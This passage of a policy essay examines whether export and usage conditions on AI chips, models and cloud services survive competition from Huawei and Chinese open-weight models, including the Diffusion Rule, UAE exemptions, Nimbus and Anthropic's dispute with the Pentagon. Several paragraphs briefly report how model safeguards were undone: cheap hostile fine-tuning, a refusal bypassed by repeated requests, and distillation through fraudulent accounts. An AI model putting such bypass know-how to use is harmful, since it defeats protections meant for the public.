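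The legal form of a restriction also affected how long it lasted. The missile regime is voluntary, so the executive branch could reinterpret it with an announcement. Satellite controls lasted longer partly because Congress had written them into law. In the Saudi deal, the nine criteria in the Atomic Energy Act survived, while the demands that rested mostly on policy did not. This may be partly because the criteria were easier for Saudi Arabia to accept. A law is also a stronger obstacle only if it is hard to waive. The defence law for the 2020 fiscal year essentially required the Additional Protocol for new nuclear agreements, but it let a president proceed without the protocol by sending Congress a report justifying the decision. The Trump administration sent its report in November 2025.

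## Conditions on AI chips and data centres

The United States has a much larger lead in AI chips than it had in drones, satellites or reactors. Nvidia earns 81 percent of data-centre chip revenue, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*. That lead should make American conditions easier to keep, but Washington repeatedly tightened and loosened its terms in 2025 and 2026.

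### How much Huawei can supply

Chris McGuire, who served on the US National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, told Tom's Hardware that the alternative to American AI chips is "no AI chips". If he is right, a buyer that rejects an American condition has no other supplier. The opposing view is that restrictions and delays hand markets to Huawei. In the newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game*, Jordamøn (2026) argues that Chinese planners learned from three and a half years of changing American rules not to depend on American chips.

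Huawei began mass production of its Ascend 950PR chip in April 2026 and aimed to make 750,000 by the end of the year, according to Jordamøn. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best. Stan compared the 2,008 chips that Huawei offered Egypt to a few hundred top Nvidia processors. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 500, one top Nvidia chip matches about four to seven Ascends, and Huawei's target equals roughly 110,000 to 190,000 top Nvidia chips. This conversion is rough, partly because the Egyptian offer may have included some older models.

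Two Gulf companies alone wanted more than that. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 at one point sought 100,000 Nvidia chips a year, and that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, announced plans for 600,000 over three years.

Chinese companies also want most of what Huawei makes. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei can't meet demand, and it recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, blaming a component shortage. US export controls also stop Chinese chip makers from buying the latest AI memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei now designs its own memory but has said little about how much it can make.

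The shortage may ease. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer at the centre of Beijing's investment in advanced chips, planned to double its 7-nanometre production in 2026, according to Jordamøn. Huawei plans new chips for 2027 and 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before. Nvidia is improving its chips too, so Huawei will not necessarily close the gap. But a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times thinks the effective gap is already narrowing, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and run them on Chinese ones. Huawei's chips are probably a closer substitute for Nvidia's when a foreign buyer only wants to run models.

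Huawei's foreign business was still tiny in 2026. The figures below come from Stan, Just Security, Lee, and ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

| Offer or project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips for buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | About 2,000 chips | No completed sale |
| Huawei chips for Egypt, 2026 | 2,008 chips | Bid |
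| Huawei cluster in southern China for foreign customers | $150 million | Running since November 2026 |
| Nvidia chips for G42 and Humain | Up to 35,000 each | Licensed in November 2025 |
| Data centre in Egypt with Nvidia technology | $1 billion | Announced in September 2026 |

In 2025 Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best model, because it was making too few of the best one. Huawei's Egyptian bid included its newest chips, and the head of its cloud business in Latin America said in June that the company was considering selling Ascend chips there too (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). If Malaysia chooses Huawei for its national AI project, it will be the first foreign government known to have formally picked Chinese AI chips over American ones (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту,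 попри попередження США*).

Huawei can also serve foreign customers without exporting any chips. On 30 November 2026 its cloud business began selling computing time on Ascend 950 clusters overseas, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A foreign company that needs a modest amount of computing power can now rent it from Huawei, but a government that wants to keep its data at home would be less interested in a cluster in southern China.

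McGuire's view therefore holds for large orders, since no government or company could have replaced 35,000 Nvidia chips with Chinese ones in 2026. It is less accurate for small orders, because Huawei can set aside 2,000 chips for a customer that Beijing wants to win, even while domestic customers wait. Washington took even the small Egyptian bid seriously enough to offer better chips, and a supplier can keep its conditions by making its offer more attractive.

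The evidence that restrictions help Huawei win markets is stronger in China than elsewhere. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there. But American rules blocked sales of the best chips to China altogether, and Beijing was already paying to replace them. China's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether a security audit would drive a buyer in Egypt or Malaysia to Huawei.

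### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and most of it was due to take effect on 15 May. The rule divided the world into three groups (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*). A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained barred from buying advanced chips. Most of the world fell into a middle group, where the terms depended on how many chips a buyer wanted.

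A company in the middle group could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States. A data-centre operator could exceed the cap if it met strict security standards and reported extensively on its operations. American operators had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States, and large American cloud companies could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

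The rule also covered the weights of models trained on the largest clusters. Companies could not store these weights in arms-embargoed countries, and could export them only to organisations headquartered in a closely allied country, under strict cybersecurity standards.

Just before the May deadline, as President Trump prepared to visit the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the old rule until November 2026, when it noted that the rule had "never been enforced". No buyer had to decide whether to accept the rule's terms, so the episode cannot show whether those terms would have driven buyers to a rival supplier.

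Actual competition from Huawei probably had little to do with the withdrawal. Huawei's offers of about 2,000 chips in 2025 were for its second-best model, so each order would probably have provided less computing power than a company could buy from Nvidia without a licence. The caps and security standards applied to much bigger projects, and Huawei had nothing comparable to offer for those.

Other, stronger pressures came from American companies, which wanted to sell abroad, and from friendly governments such as India's and Israel's, which objected to their place in the middle group. Fear of future competition also played a part. Sacks warned that the Gulf states would turn to China, and even Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who wanted to keep a version of the tiers, described China as a potential competitor that could grow quickly if American restrictions were excessive. A supplier can give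 up conditions because it expects a rival, even before the rival's product is available.

India and Israel objected to how the rule grouped countries, not to its requirements for guarding data centres or model weights. The safety conditions may therefore have disappeared mainly because they were in the same rule as the unpopular caps. A separate security rule might have lasted longer, although data-centre operators would still have had to pay to comply with it.

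The long gap between the announcement and the formal repeal also left companies uncertain. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware that companies with existing projects carried on as usual but struggled to plan new ones, because Washington might restrict a country at any time. Some companies held back investments, while others hurried to build before the rules changed again. Such uncertainty gives a buyer a reason to look for another supplier even if the current terms are mild.

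### Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, the Biden administration spent months helping to broker the 2024 deal in which G42 gave up Chinese equipment to work with Microsoft, and it never reached the wider agreement it wanted with the UAE's government.

After the Diffusion Rule ended, older licensing rules still limited chip sales to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. It attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on promised investments. By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch, according to Just Security.

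That month the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for selected buyers in the UAE. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) lists who qualifies:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027. To keep their approval, they must have become companies with headquarters in the United States by then, or apply again.
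- Eight American AI companies and their subsidiaries. Others can ask to join the list.

Every other buyer in the UAE still needs a licence, including companies that the government owns.

Just Security argues that Washington gave up important protections. The Commerce Department had imposed its security conditions and the limits on remote use by Chinese companies through licences, so neither applies to new chips that a listed buyer can get without a licence. The article adds that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

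The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) emphasises the UAE's commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. Morrison Foerster add that an American export control officer works in the UAE, and that the bureau regards its close cooperation with Emirati authorities as a safeguard against diversion.

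These accounts are compatible. The UAE still has commitments, but they are more general and harder to enforce than the terms of a licence. A licence lets the Commerce Department require specific protections at a specific site and refuse the next shipment if the buyer neglects them. For G42, the expiry date preserves some of this leverage. The armed forces have no such deadline, and without a licence the department has no routine opportunity to restrict how they use the chips, although some general bans on dangerous uses still apply.

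G42 also faces a new and very demanding condition. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that it will become an American company with mostly American owners. The change in ownership would give Washington more oversight of G42, but would not by itself require better security at data centres.

Competition from rival suppliers is a poor explanation for the July rule. Huawei had offered Gulf buyers a couple of thousand chips when G42 wanted 100,000 a year. During the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones and missiles had also hit data centres in the UAE, and construction there had become slower and more expensive. If the terms had depended only on where else the UAE could buy chips, Washington would have had no obvious reason to relax them then.

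But the war had made the UAE more valuable as a military partner, and the Commerce Department cited the UAE's support for the American campaign as a reason for the change. A Just Security article suggests that business ties may also have helped. The UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The article does not establish that the purchase influenced the rule.

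Lee reports that Chinese technology companies have made dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, so Saudi Arabia could presumably turn to China about as easily as the UAE. If competition from Huawei had forced Washington to relax its terms, both countries should have benefited, but only the UAE did. The exemption therefore looks more like a strategic waiver than a response to competition. It could still spread, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the same treatment.

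### H200 chips for China

The United States had refused to allow sales of H200 chips to China, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing them case by case. It limited total shipments to China to half the volume sold to American users, and exporters had to certify that the sales would not materially delay American orders. The chips also had to be tested in an American laboratory. Tang and Tran explain that this requirement let the government collect a 25 percent tariff as well, because the chips could not go straight from Taiwan to China.

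The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. Tang and Tran cite one estimate that the new policy would have let Chinese companies buy nearly a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

Competition was part of the reason for this change. One apparent aim was to keep Chinese companies using American chips, which matters only if they might otherwise switch to Huawei's. As with drones, the United States dropped a refusal to sell but kept conditions on the sales it allowed.

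Beijing then blocked the sales. Chinese customs agents were told in January to stop H200 imports, according to Jordamøn, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from selling the chip in China. The two governments' demands were also incompatible, since Washington required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad. Tang and Tran describe a partial block, in which Beijing approved some imports of foreign chips, sometimes on condition that the buyer also bought a minimum amount of Chinese hardware.

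Huawei made it possible for China to reject the American conditions, but it could not make up for the lost computing power. Beijing accepted that shortage to guarantee customers for its own chip industry. It had launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in 2024, well before Washington offered the H200, and Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers. The American customer checks may have added to Beijing's fear of espionage, but dropping them would probably not have changed its policy.

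Many Chinese companies would have chosen differently. Smuggling cases show that they wanted Nvidia chips badly enough to break the law, and others rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A government building a domestic chip industry can therefore refuse an offer that its companies would accept. Few other countries could do the same, because few have a chip industry to protect.

The lack of sales gave Washington a commercial reason to soften its conditions, but its next major rule restricted the foreign data centres that Chinese companies were using.

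### The rule of November 2026

Since the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters have needed an American licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule treats data centres that work together as a single site, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading its Chinese customers across connected buildings.

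Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what people see, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption also lets foreign data centres keep part of their business with Chinese internet companies, which makes the condition less costly.

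The other change requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned in 2025 that new controls in Southeast Asia could push smuggling towards India or Latin America. Brazil's inclusion suggests that Washington now has a similar concern.

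Washington also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions, more licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. It could add companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List. A country that could replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would still have to consider how import restrictions would affect its sales to the United States. Washington can therefore impose stricter conditions than it could if it relied only on the quality gap between the two companies' chips.

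The rule shows that a supplier can tighten its conditions as competition grows. Washington imposed a new burden on its customers even though Huawei had already spent more than a year looking for buyers abroad. Huawei's cluster for foreign customers had opened only days before the rule, and its overseas cloud service followed less than two weeks after it.

Concern about diversion seems to have outweighed fear of losing sales. The Commerce Department issued the rule without the usual public comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An unusual line in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that officials outside the export agency pushed for the change. The rule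 also followed several smuggling cases and came amid predictions that the new Congress would examine chip diversion closely.

The new country licences may cost Nvidia some sales to local operators, but other American companies could gain from them. American-owned buyers are exempt, so an American cloud company can get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor can.

The rule is an anti-diversion condition that applies to data centres anywhere. For new chips going to the UAE, it therefore appears to restore a limit on Chinese users that the July rule had removed. It does not restore the data-centre security terms of the earlier licences or replace the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights.

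### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia had a lot to lose from the new rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investors evidently expected the condition to be expensive. Shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 percent on 17 November, the day after the US government released the rule's text, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

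The Malaysian government nevertheless told data centres to comply. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that his ministry would notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. Malaysia was also investigating alleged re-exports of chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

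On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not apply similar restrictions to companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He said the American condition required chips made by American companies in Malaysia to go only to the United States. The November rule has no such requirement, so he may have been referring to wider trade talks. He said Malaysia accepted because it had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

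Anwar's position would let Malaysia deal with both suppliers. American-owned data centres would follow American terms, while Chinese companies could invest under their own. The national AI project could run on Huawei chips, although the number of chips was still unclear in September, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026). The project's $494 million budget is about 0.5% of the data-centre investment Malaysia has attracted since 2021. The project could give Huawei an important first customer, but it would not replace the business that depends on American chips.

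Singapore's response was milder, and its ministries did not publicly threaten to buy from China. They said they were studying the rule, consulting companies and the US authorities, and looking for ways to give Singaporean businesses "trusted access" to the technology, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

These responses came within about two weeks of the rule, so they show what governments were willing to say but not yet what data centre operators will do. An operator might drop its Chinese customers, apply for a licence to serve them, or keep serving them without one and hope to avoid detection. Some Chinese companies may move their work to Huawei's clusters, which would be leakage. Washington could still consider that a success, because those companies would be using weaker chips.

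Enforcement in Malaysia already looks difficult. Johari said that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying advanced chips, and he asked Washington for the names of companies importing them from Nvidia, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Exporters that use the exemption for American-owned buyers must now report their shipments, which will give Washington part of that list. Washington may have no complete record of earlier sales, because only the Diffusion Rule required a licence for most of them, and Washington never enforced it.

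## Conditions on the use of models and cloud services

The first premise of the argument, that a rival offers something close enough, is much easier to defend for models than for chips. A buyer that rejects the terms on an American AI model can usually download a Chinese one that is a few months behind, or rent it from one of several hosting companies, while a buyer that rejects the American terms on a large order of chips can't get the same computing power elsewhere.

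### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

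Other measurements show a wider gap, particularly for hacking. The table adds figures from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Source | Ability | Gap in months |
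|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best Chinese open model | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open model | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

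Developers cannot tune a model to a test they have never seen, so results on the private benchmarks suggest that public scores somewhat overstate the abilities of open models. All the figures compare released models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Kimi is also cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that at its October launch Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text), half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. A customer that sends a model a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back would pay about $4,000 for Kimi and $8,000 for Opus, if both need the same number of tokens. The supplier of Opus can impose conditions that burden that customer only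 if Opus is worth at least $4,000 a month more to the customer than Kimi is.

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. A November 2026 report from the chairs of two US House committees, who investigated for seven months, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* says the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026). The committee report attributes the spread of these models to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. It is good evidence that a substitute exists. But no company in it seems to have switched to escape a use restriction, so it is only weak evidence that conditions drive customers away.

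The chairs want Washington to act against Chinese models. Three companies are too few to establish those models' market share, and the chairs concede that much of the use is hard to track.

The Chinese offer may get worse. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some big companies to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. Beijing could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

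### Why a downloaded model cannot carry an enforceable condition

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off access to the model. AISI point out that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor all users, ban them or withdraw the model.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still do so after it is downloaded, but users can undo that training. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing a leading Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing time, but it can be far lower. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training.

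Qi and colleagues did this to a downloaded model and also to one hosted by OpenAI, which let customers retrain it through their accounts. Hosting a model therefore doesn't always prevent this. But OpenAI could inspect the training examples, close the account or stop offering the service, and the developer of the downloaded model could do none of these things.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

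A licence can still bind a large company, which has a public product, revenue and lawyers. This is probably why the new Chinese licences aim their commercial terms at large users. A use restriction in the same licence would do little to stop a criminal gang that downloads the model in secret. US export controls don't cover such downloads either, since the short-lived control on weights applied only to closed models.

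Many customers rent an open model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The host could enforce a condition, but a customer who dislikes its terms can move to another host that runs the same model. The first host then has no advantage in quality to make up for the burden of its terms.

Hosts have more power as a group than individually. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. A government elsewhere may be able to download a large model but still need somebody else's data centre to run it.

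### Microsoft and the Israeli phone recordings

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that after a review the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August, the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

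A supplier that can switch off a service may still not know when to do it. Microsoft, for example, would probably not have found the breach by itself. It had promised not to look at customers' content, so its review examined its own business records, and Smith acknowledged that the reporters had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

The unit also acted before Microsoft did. It transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, according to the Guardian. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so the claim about the destination relies on those sources.

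The restriction ended Microsoft's part in this project, but the company kept its other business with the Israeli military. There is little sign that the surveillance ended. The unit lost some AI tools and had to move off Azure, but it seems to have kept the recordings. A refusal by every large cloud company might have achieved more, because the unit had reportedly turned to Azure when the army's own servers could not hold so many calls.

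### The Nimbus contract

Israel had already secured other cloud suppliers on terms that reportedly prevent them from doing what Microsoft did. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. In October 2025 the same three outlets, citing leaked finance ministry documents, reported that the contract bars the two companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if the government breaks their standard terms of service. Under the reported terms, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A company that cut it off would face financial penalties and legal action.

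Google has said that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. That could be true even if the contract removes Google's remedy for a breach, but Google then could not enforce the policy.

Microsoft also bid for Nimbus, and according to the Guardian's sources, its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. If they are right, this is the most direct evidence from the AI industry that competition removes conditions, because several suppliers wanted the contract and the buyer chose two that gave up the power to enforce their rules. The evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, and Microsoft's bid may have had other weaknesses.

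The timing helped Israel. A government has the most bargaining power while several companies are competing for its business, and much less after it has moved its ministries onto one company's servers. Israeli officials reportedly feared that employees or shareholders would later press the suppliers to withdraw, so they used the competition in 2021 to protect against that. Google and Amazon gave up the option to withdraw in exchange for the revenue.

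### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute over a use restriction took place within the United States and did not involve an export, but the customer objected to the restriction and had other suppliers. The court record includes the negotiations.

Anthropic's policy for the US Defense Department already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were "purely contractual", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The weights were never public, but the company had little more technical control than a developer has over a model that others have downloaded.

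In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so a supplier that kept a stricter limit could no longer win the department's business. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", none of which had raised the same concerns.

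Hegseth also called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That threat would have made little sense if the other vendors' models had been just as useful. The department evidently thought it would lose something by switching, but it objected to a supplier's veto strongly enough to accept the loss.

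On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for hostile parties that might sabotage military systems. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

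OpenAI published part of that agreement. It allows all lawful purposes but rules out using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said that it opposed the same two uses as Anthropic and would protect its limits by keeping the models in the cloud, running its own safety filters and involving its security-cleared staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to employees. The published wording adds little to existing rules, some of which the department can rewrite. But if OpenAI's filters work as described, it may be more able to detect a prohibited use than Anthropic was.

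The restriction let Anthropic stay out of uses it considered unsafe, at an uncertain financial cost. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and that it gave the courts evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But an appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) noted that Amodei expected the "vast majority" of customers to be unaffected. The order also cited evidence that Anthropic had gained financially, because its app rose to second place in the App Store. A supplier that refuses one customer can attract others who admire the refusal, and their business offsets some of the lost revenue.

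It is harder to tell whether the restriction prevented anything. The Pentagon said at the time that it had no interest in either use, and there is no public evidence that it has since used a rival's model for either. But Anthropic's explicit ban no longer restricts the Pentagon, and Hegseth has ordered officials not to accept a similar ban from any other supplier.

The government did much more than choose another vendor, so the case does not show the effect of competition alone. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that its measures were unlawful retaliation for criticism, though she confirmed that the department may choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion from military contracts in a separate case under a different statute, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic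 asked the full court on 13 October to rehear that case. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected that it would. Few foreign customers could threaten an American supplier in this way, so an exporter would usually risk only losing the sale.

### Bans on customers from certain countries

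OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries. It told the Financial Times that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models. These bans are mainly anti-diversion conditions, since they depend on who the customer is and not on what it does.

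Ordinary customers in China had alternatives to OpenAI. When OpenAI tightened its blocking of users in China in mid-2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu advertised offers for developers who switched to them. This was leakage, because OpenAI's rule stayed in force but the customers went to other suppliers.

Chinese AI developers had a reason to evade the bans instead, because they could use an American model's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. The White House alleged in spring 2026 that China was doing this on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The House Homeland Security Committee cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about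 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The bans therefore stopped the companies from knowingly serving these customers and made access more expensive and less reliable, but a determined developer could still use the models. The House chairs attribute much of China's apparent progress to copying, which better enforcement could stop. If they are right, stopping it would widen the quality gap and make it easier for American suppliers to impose all their other conditions.

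The gap has not visibly widened so far. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The gap might have narrowed faster without the bans, or Chinese developers might depend less on copying than the chairs believe.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

People who defend restrictions on hosted models can point out that customers still want the best model. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will spread mostly in repetitive automated work. It also observes that many people keep paying for the most intelligent model because each new closed model makes more valuable tasks possible. The US government had blacklisted Anthropic, but in April 2026 White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos,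 a new model with exceptional hacking ability, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Anthropic's technical lead kept it in talks with the government, but the court record does not give the terms, so the lead may not have preserved the company's use restrictions.

Anthropic limited access to the preview version of Mythos and offered it for defensive security work. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest systems before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. In June, the Risky Business cybersecurity newsletter argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models were already making such limits pointless.

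That was premature in June but looked much better supported by autumn. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, also from Zhipu, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. According to public reports cited by the House chairs, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions around the start of October, using an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

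The limits on Mythos therefore created a delay of about five months. This is valuable for software flaws, because defenders can fix some of them before the open model arrives. It is much less useful against surveillance, because a police force that waits five months for a good enough model can then use it for years. Much surveillance doesn't need the best model either; Unit 8200, for example, most urgently needed somewhere to store the calls.

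## Conditions that are paid for, wanted by the buyer or built into the product

A supplier with only a small lead can still keep a condition if the buyer gets something in return for accepting it. The US government's main attempt to offer something in return is the American AI Exports Program, now called the American SI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. It helps American companies sell complete AI systems abroad.

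### What the American AI Exports Program pays for

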